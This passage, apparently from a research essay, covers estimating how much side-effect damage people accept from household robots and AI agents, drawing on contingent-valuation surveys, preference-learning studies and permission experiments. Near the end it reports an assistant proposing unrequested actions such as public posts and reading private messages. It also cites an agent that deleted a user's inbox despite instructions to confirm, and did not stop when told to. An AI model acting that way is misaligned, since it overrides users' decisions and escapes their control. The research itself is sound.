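Her answer then covers the whole outcome, damage and time saved together. Suppose the outcome is a stain and $b$ minutes saved. If she disapproves, the stain is worse for her than losing $b$ minutes, so its severity is above $b$; if she approves, its severity is below $b$. In the threshold model, the designer now sets the disapproval threshold himself and knows its value in minutes. By varying it, he can measure the stain's severity from yes/no answers.

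Suppose he asks one owner whether she would accept a dirty rug if the job finished sooner. She says yes to 20 minutes, no to 5, no to 10 and yes to 15. For her, the severity of the stain lies between 10 and 15 minutes. If the robot needs two and a half minutes per step, the penalty should be between 4 and 6 steps, which includes the 5 used for a mild stain in the earlier examples. The best time saving to ask about next is 12.5 minutes, because either answer halves the remaining range.

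The result applies to the circumstances she had in mind. If she is waiting for the box, a minute matters more to her than on an idle afternoon, so she would give up fewer minutes to avoid the same stain.

### From answers to a curve

People contradict themselves when an offer is close to their limit, and different people have different limits. Economists have dealt with both problems for decades using dichotomous-choice contingent valuation. They use it to value things that nobody sells, such as a wetland, by asking people whether they would pay a stated amount and varying the amount from person to person.

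*The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* (Hanemann and Kanninen, 1996) compares such a survey to a test of a poison. Each animal receives one dose and lives or dies, so one animal's result doesn't show the exact dose it could have survived. But the death rates at different doses show how tolerance varies across the population. In the survey, the amount of money is the dose and the yes or no is the response. People also avoid having to invent a number, the task that made the jurors' dollar awards so erratic.

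Suppose 500 owners each answer one question about the rug, with 100 owners at each amount of time saved.

| Time saved by crossing the rug | Owners who accept the stain |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 35% |
| 15 minutes | 65% |
| 20 minutes | 87% |
| 25 minutes | 96% |

A common choice of curve is the logistic:

$$P(\text{accept at } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-m)/q}}$$

Here $m$ is the median severity, at which half the owners accept, and $q$ measures the spread. Two rows of the table show how the fit works. The curve implies that the log odds of acceptance, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, equal $(b-m)/q$. They are −0.62 at 10 minutes and +0.62 at 15, so they cross zero halfway between, at $m=12.5$. They rise by 1.24 over five minutes, so $q$ is about 4. The middle half of the owners then have severities between about 8 and 17 minutes. With all 500 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for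 the median is about 11.6 to 13.4 minutes.

This spread is measured in minutes, unlike the spread in ordinary thumbs-downs, because the designer knows how far apart the offers were. As before, it mixes differences between owners with each owner's inconsistency.

*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 120 data sets from 51 articles with six estimation methods. All six gave a value between $18 and $21 on a textbook example, but they often disagreed widely on the real data. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between two amounts, more people agreed to pay the higher one, which may be chance when few people see each amount. In 18 per cent of the data sets, the standard logistic estimate of the average value was negative, as if people would have to be paid to accept an improvement.

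The rug's curve has a mild form of the same fault, since it predicts that 4 per cent of owners would accept the stain for no time saved. The high end of the curve matters more for setting a penalty. On average, 23 per cent of the people in those data sets still said yes at the highest amount, so the surveys set no upper limit on what the item was worth to them. The designer would have the same problem if a fifth of owners refused the stain even for 25 minutes saved, and should then offer more time until almost everyone accepts.

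The median depends on the middle of the curve, so it is fairly safe from this problem, but we can learn little from it about the owners who mind most. If the severity doubled for everyone above the median, the median would stay at 12.5 minutes. Setting a single penalty for all households therefore requires either measuring the upper tail well or deciding how much weight to give the strictest owners.

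The random assignment of amounts to people also affects the estimate. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* simulated 200 yes/no surveys from one set of answers in which people had marked their value on a card. Differences in who received which amount were enough to produce widely different estimates, even though the simulated people never contradicted themselves.

### Asking a second question

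A follow-up question gets more information from each person. If an owner would accept the stain to save 15 minutes, the designer asks whether she would accept it for a smaller saving. If she rejects the first offer, he asks about a larger saving. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, proved that asking both questions gives more precise estimates in large samples. They also found a substantial gain in precision in a survey of Californians about wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley.

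Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, compare single and double questions in the best case, where the designer chooses every amount well. They use the determinant of the information matrix to measure how precisely the data determine both the median and the spread. For $N$ people and a logistic curve, it is $0.051\,N^2q^2$ with single questions and $0.287\,N^2q^2$ with double ones. Because the determinant grows with the square of the sample size, adding a second question improves precision about as much as having $\sqrt{0.287/0.051}\approx 2.4$ times as many people.

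This requires setting the first offer at the median and the follow-ups about $1.54q$ above and below it. For the rug, the first offer would be 12.5 minutes and the follow-up about 6 or 19. The designer can't know these values before the survey, so he needs a pilot to estimate them.

The gain also depends on people basing both answers on the same underlying value. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind the two answers are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can severely distort the estimate.

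One reason is anchoring, in which the first amount a person hears shifts their later judgements towards it. Suppose a stain is worth 12.5 minutes to an owner, and her valuation moves 30 per cent of the way towards the first offer. If that offer is 20 minutes, her valuation rises to 14.75, and she refuses a second offer of 14 that she would otherwise have accepted. If it is 5 minutes, her valuation falls to 10.25, and she accepts an offer of 11 that she would otherwise have refused. A designer can detect anchoring by varying the first offer at random and checking whether the estimates rise with it.

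Cooper and colleagues list other explanations. People who agreed to the first price may see a higher one as an unfair increase, and people who refused may suspect that a lower price means an inferior version. Some may think they are haggling. An owner who turns down ten minutes and immediately hears an offer of fifteen could reasonably hold out for twenty.

Their remedy is to remove the surprise. The interviewer first says that the price will lie between two stated amounts, then asks about one of them at random, and asks about the other only if the answer could add information. In the rug example, the designer might say that crossing saves between 6 and 19 minutes. If the owner accepts the stain to save 6 minutes, the designer has no reason to ask about 19. In theory, this format keeps 68 per cent of the gain in the determinant that double questions provide.

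Cooper and colleagues tried both formats on visitors leaving a nature reserve in Sicily, asking whether they would pay for admission, with 400 people in each group. With the ordinary double question, the first answers alone gave a median willingness to pay of about 8,700 lire, with a standard error of 800. Adding the second answers raised the standard error to 10,000. When the researchers kept the follow-ups at higher prices and dropped those at lower prices, the median fell to 228 lire. When the range was announced beforehand, adding the second answers reduced the standard error from about 890 lire to 400, and the median stayed between 7,700 and 8,800 whichever follow-ups the researchers used.

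Part of that stability may come from using fewer follow-up answers, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of announcing the range. Even so, a designer who can't run a similar check should probably estimate the penalty from first answers only.

### Agreeable, careless and hypothetical answers

Some people say yes to be agreeable, whatever the amount. If a tenth of owners always do this, the share who say they accept the stain at any offer becomes 0.1 plus 0.9 times the true share. The median in the example falls from 12.5 minutes to 11.6, so the stain looks slightly less severe. The designer can reverse the question for half the owners and ask whether they would wait $b$ minutes longer for a clean rug. Among them, automatic agreement raises the median to 13.4 minutes.

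Loss aversion could also produce a gap between the two versions, so a gap doesn't prove that people are just being agreeable. If losses weigh more than gains, owners may want more minutes as compensation for a stain than they would give up to prevent it, which pushes the medians apart in the opposite direction from agreeableness. A clearer test is to include an absurd offer, such as a dirty rug and a later finish. Anyone who accepts it is probably not weighing the trade-off. Another solution is to show owners two outcomes and ask which they prefer, so they can't just say "yes".

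People may also express a general attitude and ignore how much damage the question describes. If one group would give up 12 minutes to prevent one stain and another group would give up 12 minutes to prevent ten, we can't work out a penalty per stain from their answers. Economists call this comparison a scope test. Some surveys pass it, at least roughly. *Willingness to Pay to Protect Wetlands and Reduce Wildlife Contamination* (Loomis, Hanemann and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which Californians would pay $154 a year to keep wetlands from shrinking from 85,000 acres to 27,000, and $254 for a programme that enlarged them to 125,000.

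Better data may help when a survey fails a scope test. Whitehead and colleagues cite a study in which single yes/no questions failed but a series of questions passed. The later questions in that series varied other features of the offer as well as the price, and the prices did not depend on the first answer. For the rug, such a series would vary the number of stains and the minutes saved. The answers would also show whether ten stains are ten times as bad as one, which a robot assumes when it adds the same penalty for each stain.

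Hypothetical bias is harder to remove. People tend to promise more money in a survey than they pay when the money is real, so owners who only imagine waiting may overstate how long they would wait for a clean rug. Economists try to reduce this bias by describing the question as a vote on a policy with a compulsory tax and convincing people that the result could affect what happens. In theory, people then have no reason to misstate their preference.

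Respondents may still doubt the stated terms of a trade-off. *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation* reports estimates up to 61 per cent higher or 82 per cent lower than those from people who believed the stated benefit and cost. An owner who hears "15 minutes sooner" may likewise suspect that the robot will be late anyway.

A household robot has an advantage over a survey because it can ask just before a real delivery and then do what the owner chooses. She then waits the extra minutes or cleans the rug, and learns whether the estimate of the time saved was right. But the robot can ask this way only about trade-offs that actually arise in the house. If the clean route always takes ten minutes longer, her answers show only whether avoiding the stain is worth more or less than ten minutes to her.

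### How much a broken rule is worth

Robotics researchers have used the same kind of trade-off to find out how strongly people feel about the rules they set for a robot. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to draw traffic rules on a map of a simulated industrial site. They could mark one-way or two-way roads, slow zones and areas the robot should avoid. The program then showed them two routes for the same job, listing each route's duration and the rules it broke, and they picked one.

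Each rule $k$ has a hidden weight $w_k$, measured in time, and the total cost of a path $P$ is

$$C(P)=t(P)+\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(P)$$

where $t(P)$ is the travel time and $\phi_k(P)$ counts the segments of the path to which the rule applies. Weights are positive for violations and negative for using a preferred road. If a person picks path $P$ over path $Q$, the method concludes that $C(P)\le C(Q)$.

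Suppose a route that obeys every rule takes 100 seconds, and a shortcut takes 70 seconds but crosses three segments of an area the robot should avoid. If the person picks the shortcut, she considers crossing the three segments no worse than a 30-second delay, so the weight is at most 10 seconds per segment. If she picks the longer route, the weight is at least 10 seconds per segment. The slider that Wilde and colleagues later developed also records how strong the preference is, but a plain choice is enough to set these limits.

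The program starts from the strictest interpretation, in which the robot may break a rule only if it has no other way to reach the goal. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. The program stops when all the remaining combinations lead to the same routes, or after 20 questions.

Thirty-one people each drew between 10 and 38 rules. All but one then accepted at least one route that departed from their original specification. On average, they chose the alternative over the current route in 44 per cent of the comparisons. The robot's routes took on average 1.81 times as long as the fastest routes before the questions and 1.55 times as long afterwards, a reduction of about 14 per cent. The reduction was largest for the people whose rules had slowed the robot most.

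These people evidently objected in general to some things that they would accept to save enough time. If they had only given each violation a thumbs-down, a designer would have concluded that the rules mattered much more to them than they did. But the 14 per cent doesn't show that the learned weights were right, because the program began with the strictest rules and almost any accepted violation would make the robot faster. The participants also never had to wait for a slow robot or work beside one that broke their rules, so their choices were as hypothetical as those in a survey.

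Some of them commented that they had rejected a route because it broke a minor and a major rule together, although they would have accepted the minor violation alone. The model correctly infers from such a rejection that the two violations together outweigh the time saved, but it cannot infer which one was responsible. Asking about one kind of damage at a time avoids this ambiguity, if a suitable route exists.

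Four of the 31 people gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. The method treats every answer as certain, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) replaced the strict limits with probabilities, so that a surprising answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them. This version was tested in simulation.

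### Changing the floor plan to vary the benefit

A fixed building offers only a few trade-offs, so *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot invent surroundings in which a person's choice would reveal more. The method samples several sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs and computes the best path for each. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should remove the most uncertainty. An outer search changes the environment, for instance by replacing grass with gravel along the shortest street, to find the version with the most informative pair.

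In the earlier floor plans, where the direct route took 10 steps, the best plan depended on how bad the stain was when the clean route took 17 steps, but not when it took 14. A robot in the 14-step house could therefore imagine the 17-step one and ask the owner which path she prefers there. From her choice, it would learn whether avoiding the stain is worth more or less to her than 7 extra steps.

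In simulations of three tasks, the rewards CRED learned correlated with the true rewards at 0.91 to 0.998. Tung and colleagues then tested the method on 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In a delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for a method that used random paths in random surroundings. In a task where a robot arm carried coffee across a table, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but the difference was not statistically significant.

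The study gives little evidence of how much people mind damage, because the researchers told participants what to prefer. In the delivery task, they told participants to avoid asphalt roads and said that grass might use more energy. The reward treated as correct penalized each unit of path length and added a penalty five times as large for each unit on asphalt. Participants weren't told this ratio, so their answers could not be expected to reproduce it. CRED is a promising way to choose trade-off questions, but it still has to be tested with people who answer from their own preferences. Because its questions use imagined surroundings, the answers are also open to hypothetical bias again.

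### Checking a finished reward

The same reasoning can expose a bad exchange rate after someone has written the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose working out what gamble a reward would accept and asking whether people would accept it too. They compare a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that crashes halfway there. If $G$ is the total reward for each outcome, the reward is indifferent between parking and driving when the probability $p$ of a successful trip satisfies

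$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

At any higher chance of success, the reward favours driving.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre, subtracts 200 for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points. A crash halfway earns 50 for progress and loses 200, for a total of −150. If the car completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when $100p-150(1-p)=0$, which gives $p=0.6$. At that rate, the car completes one and a half trips for each crash, so it covers 15 kilometres plus the 5 before the crash. A car that crashes every 20 kilometres on average therefore scores as well as a parked one, and a car that crashes any less often scores better.

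With a reward like this one, dividing the crash penalty by the reward per kilometre gives the exchange rate directly. Here, a penalty of 200 points and a reward of 10 points per kilometre give 20 kilometres per crash. If people would tolerate a crash only every 500,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be 5 million points, which is 25,000 times larger.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher total for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so they failed regardless of crash risk. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the most cautious one, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such a driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The designers of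 eight of the functions described their process, and all of them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

A realistic crash penalty could teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, just as a large stain penalty can keep a robot from delivering its box. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The final reward then still reflects the risk that people accept.

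The same calculation works for the rug. Suppose the clean route takes 14 steps, and the direct route takes 10 but leaves a mild stain with probability $x$. With a penalty of 5 per stain, the two routes are equally good when $14=10+5x$, so $x=0.8$. The robot prefers the direct route as long as it stains the rug on fewer than four deliveries in five. At two and a half minutes per step, 80 mild stains per hundred deliveries are an even trade under this reward for saving almost 17 hours.

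An owner who would trade one stain for 15 minutes may well refuse that bargain. Her two answers can still be consistent, because 80 stains on the same rug could be more than 80 times as bad as one. If she would accept at most 20 stains per hundred deliveries, the penalty has to be $4/0.2=20$ steps, four times the value that fitted a single mild stain. The higher figure is the better guide for a robot that will cross the same rug every day, since it comes from a question about what the robot will do.

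## How much damage people accept for a finished task

In *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021), Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked members of the public how much trouble they would tolerate from a machine that completes its task. They asked about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast over potholes and braking hard at stop signs.

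The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and first checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They invited 300 to the main survey, all over 30, because older participants are less likely to game such surveys. They threw out incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute. Saisubramanian's talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* gives 183 valid responses for each case. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe what is evidently the same survey with 180, and report these results:

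| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to tolerate the effect | 76.7% | 87.8% (bumpy ride), 57.2% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the effect doesn't diminish | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Willing to install something that prevents it | 74.5% | 92.5% |

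Most people would put up with a bumpy ride, and far fewer with hard braking. That order is believable, but as with thumbs-downs, the shares don't show how much worse the braking is. If people's limits follow a normal distribution, the bumpy ride is 1.16 standard deviations below the average limit and hard braking is 0.18 below. With an average limit of 4 minutes, hard braking is a third worse than the bumpy ride if the standard deviation is 1 minute, and about seven times as bad if it is 3 minutes.

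Tolerating an effect is also different from approving of it. An owner may dislike the wet wall, give the robot a thumbs-down and keep using it. However many thumbs-downs she gives, they set only a lower limit on the severity. If "tolerate" means that she would rather have the robot and the wet wall than no robot, her tolerance sets an upper limit.

If she would otherwise spend 20 minutes mopping, the spray is less bad for her than that. This limit is loose, and it is measured in mopping rather than in the robot's units of waiting time. If she would happily wait an hour for the robot rather than mop for 20 minutes, the limit in waiting time is at least an hour.

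The scores from 1 to 5 add little, because a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any specific amount of damage or delay. They also don't fit the yes/no answers very well, since at least one respondent in ten would tolerate the household robot's spray but gave a tolerance score of 1 or 2.

For many people, tolerance seems to depend on the machine improving. About a third of those asked about the robot, and two-fifths of those asked about the car, said they might trust it less if the effect continued. Saisubramanian concludes that people will tolerate mild to moderate effects but want as little of them as possible. Lenient approval produces a penalty of zero for tolerable effects, which would therefore be wrong. The trust answers also suggest that the twentieth wet wall may be worse than the first, but a robot that adds a fixed penalty for each wet wall gives both the same weight.

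The question most relevant to slack was whether people would accept a less efficient job, such as a longer route. According to the talk, they were "generally willing", and more so for the car, since human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. The talk gives no percentages or amounts of extra time, so a designer can conclude that people will accept some slack, but not how much.

### Paying to prevent the damage

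The survey's question about money came closest to giving an exchange rate. For the household robot, the preventive measure was a protective sheet on the surface. Of the people willing to install one, 64 per cent would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer didn't supply it. That is about 48 per cent of all respondents, so the median respondent values the sheet at slightly under $10.

However, the $10 sheet prevents every future spray, and the respondents didn't say how many they expected. It costs five cents per spray prevented if the robot would have wet the wall 200 times, or a dollar if it would have done so ten times. People may also have refused because they didn't want a sheet on their wall. For the car, 62 per cent would pay $50 for a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed.

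Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method, environment shaping, relies on this willingness to help. The robot shows the user a few sample routes, and the user looks for a change to the room that prevents enough damage to be worth making, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. In a simulated box-pushing room, five or fewer sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. This worked even when the robot could not have avoided the damage by itself.

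A comparison robot stopped using each action a person had disapproved of. With up to 500 answers, it did about as much damage as a robot with no feedback, because it could replace a forbidden action with another that was just as bad. If the owner is willing to cover the rug, the robot no longer needs to know how many extra steps it should take to avoid staining it.

All of these answers are open to hypothetical bias, because people were judging imagined damage. The side effects were also easy to forgive. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat reversibility as separate from severity, and contrast marks on a wall, which someone can paint over, with a broken vase. Water on a wall usually dries on its own, so three-quarters of people tolerating it is weak evidence that they would tolerate a stained carpet.

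### What owners complain about

People who review a robot they own have lived with what it did. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,072 Amazon reviews of robots that vacuum floors, clean pools or grills, or mow lawns. More than four-fifths were about vacuum cleaners. Two people sorted the failures into twelve types, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested how well complaints about each type predicted the star rating.

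Many owners were happy with an imperfect robot. Failures appeared in 24 per cent of five-star reviews and 68 per cent of four-star ones. Ratings fell as the number of complaints rose, with a rank correlation of −0.71. They fell most when a robot broke or stopped working properly over time, or when it didn't complete its task.

The "safety" type covers damage to the home, swallowing objects, falling downstairs, hurting people or pets, and catching fire. It had one of the smallest effects on ratings, and owners were more likely than usual to mention it as an aside. This doesn't necessarily mean that owners care little about damage.

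But Honig and colleagues point out that safety failures were rare in the data, and a rare failure can't explain much of the variation in ratings, however bad it is. Suppose floor damage lowers a rating by three stars but appears in one review in a hundred, while getting stuck lowers a rating by one star and appears in twenty. Getting stuck then lowers the average rating by 0.2 stars and floor damage by only 0.03, even though floor damage has three times the effect on each review that mentions it. To estimate severity, a designer would have to compare reviews that mention damage with otherwise similar reviews that don't.

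The best model predicted only 70 per cent of ratings correctly from the twelve failure types. Guessing five stars every time would have done nearly as well, since 65 per cent of all the reviews had five stars. Reviews are also a skewed sample, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write them, and some are fake.

Honig and colleagues also summarise Carames and colleagues' analysis of 1,740 robot vacuum reviews. When owners had to solve a problem with the robot, 63 per cent of the experiences were negative, and the owners who had these negative experiences were unwilling to change their behaviour or surroundings. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, 74.5 per cent of respondents said they would install a protective sheet. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that real owners may be less helpful than survey respondents.

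Reactions to software agents have the same limitation as the star ratings. For example, the engineers' complaints in *The Verification Horizon* show how often they objected to unrequested changes, but not how much a typical unrequested change bothered them.

### When people want to decide for themselves

When the stakes are high, people may prefer to take over rather than trust a robot to be careful. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, to rank four ways of running the same household robot. It could be fully autonomous, learn from its user's demonstrations, or be controlled remotely by a hired operator or by the user. The participants also rated how severe the consequences of each task could be and how involved they wanted to be. The researchers analysed six tasks and dropped two that had confused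 people.

For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants liked the autonomous robot and the one they could teach. For feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, their most common first choice was to control the robot themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to control the robot themselves, and the autonomous robot came last.

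The participants wanted the child to have a snack and wanted to control how the robot made it. A penalty can't express this preference, however large it is, because a high enough penalty for a dangerous snack will lead an autonomous robot to make no snack at all. A robot that only weighs task reward against penalties also needs the option to stop and hand the decision to its owner.

The study had only 21 participants, 18 of them women, and they responded to descriptions rather than to a robot at home. The tasks also differed in ways other than risk. For example, some participants wanted a human to control the robot during the board game so that the mother would feel less lonely.

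Owners may accept more independence from a robot that they have corrected themselves. On a five-point scale of how much control people felt they had, the researchers' model predicts 2.5 for the robot that users teach and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one, although both act on their own. This is encouraging for robots that learn from approval, but the study didn't test one that learns only from thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

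### What people approve when an agent asks

Software agents that handle email, purchases and files often ask users before they act, and the users' answers are closer to observed behaviour than survey responses are. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and seven that went beyond them.

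One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The table shows the share of requests that people approved, and its last column includes only people whose rule was "ask".

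| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
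| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People clearly distinguished between a phone call and a public post, but less so between permanent and temporary effects. In the first group, 12 of 34 people approved the permanent deletion, the same number as approved the insurance. Perhaps permanence hardly mattered here because few people care about an old timesheet. The study can't separate permanence from the value of what is lost, because it included only one unrequested deletion.

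The two purchases provide a rough check on whether people respond to the size of a cost. In the first group, 12 people approved spending $12 and 11 approved spending $25. But insurance and a lounge pass are different products, and some people may have wanted the lounge. Approval of an unrequested action depends on its benefit as well as its harm, so a refusal rate of 65 per cent could mean that the action was harmful or just useless.

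The group that set its own rules was less cautious in its later choices than those rules suggested. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. That rate is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But even if we count every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal, 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided case by case.

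The reason is unclear, but people who have set up rules may feel protected and check less carefully. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan assigned all later recruits to the group with rules.

Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. The outcomes matched those preferences only about three-quarters of the time in the first two groups, and letting people set rules did not improve the match. None of the purchases or deletions was real, so people may choose differently with their own accounts.

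Evidence from real use suggests that many people stop deciding at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review of actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a technical command without making clear what it would do to the files. People in Yan's first group took about eight seconds per decision, and at that rate 300 requests would take 40 minutes.

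These are reports of problems, so we can't use them to estimate how common automatic approval is, but they do show that a record of approvals can be worthless as evidence of what damage people tolerate. Someone who has switched on automatic approval approves every deletion, whether of a spare copy or a year's work, and an agent that learned from her record would set both penalties to zero. Her approval of a command she didn't understand is no better as evidence.

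People also can't always correct the mistake by interrupting. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. When damage is hard to undo, an objection halfway through may come too late, so the agent needs to determine how severe the damage would be, or at least ask, before it starts.

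Predicting the user's answers might reduce the number of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes a system by Shukla and colleagues that uses the context and the user's earlier decisions to predict whether she will grant access to data. But a predicted permission, like an actual one, doesn't show how much the user would mind if the agent got it wrong.

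### Choosing defaults and asking the owner

A robot or agent needs some initial penalties and some slack before its owner has answered any questions. The studies can help rank the penalties. For instance, a car could start with a higher penalty for hard braking than for a bumpy ride, and an assistant could start with a higher penalty for public posts than for phone calls. Effects that most people tolerate should still have a small positive penalty, so that the machine avoids them when it easily can.

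The studies are less useful for choosing how much slack to allow. Respondents' general willingness to accept a longer route supports a default above zero, but it is as consistent with 5 per cent of the task time as with the 15 per cent used in the box-pushing experiments. A designer who wants a better default could repeat the survey, telling each respondent how long the delay would be and varying its length between respondents.

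An agent can also use approval rates to decide when to ask, if it has an estimate of how bad the side effect is. Suppose an unwanted call to the airport is as bad for the user as losing one minute. In Yan's first group, 12 per cent refused the call, so calling without asking would waste an average of seven seconds per user, slightly less than the eight seconds a question takes. Suppose an unwanted public post is as bad as losing ten minutes. Since 79 per cent refused it, posting without asking would waste an average of almost eight minutes per user, so the agent should ask first or, since nobody requested the post, not post at all.

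The refusal rates in this calculation come from real people, but the one minute and the ten minutes are invented. An unwanted call might be as bad as losing five minutes, for example if it reached the user's employer instead of an airport. The average loss would then be 35 seconds, and the agent should ask about the call too. The agent would need a severity from the user, or a cautious guess until it had one.

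The owner therefore still has to say how much longer a delivery may take and how many minutes a stain on the rug is worth to her. The robot can ask about the stain the first time the clean route takes, say, ten minutes longer. It should also ask whether she would rather cover the rug, and whether it must never cross anything in the house, such as the inherited carpet, without checking with her. Her answers will need updating, because the survey respondents who tolerated a side effect often expected it to become less frequent. If the robot is still staining the rug after a month, an owner who once accepted a stain to save 15 minutes may no longer accept one.
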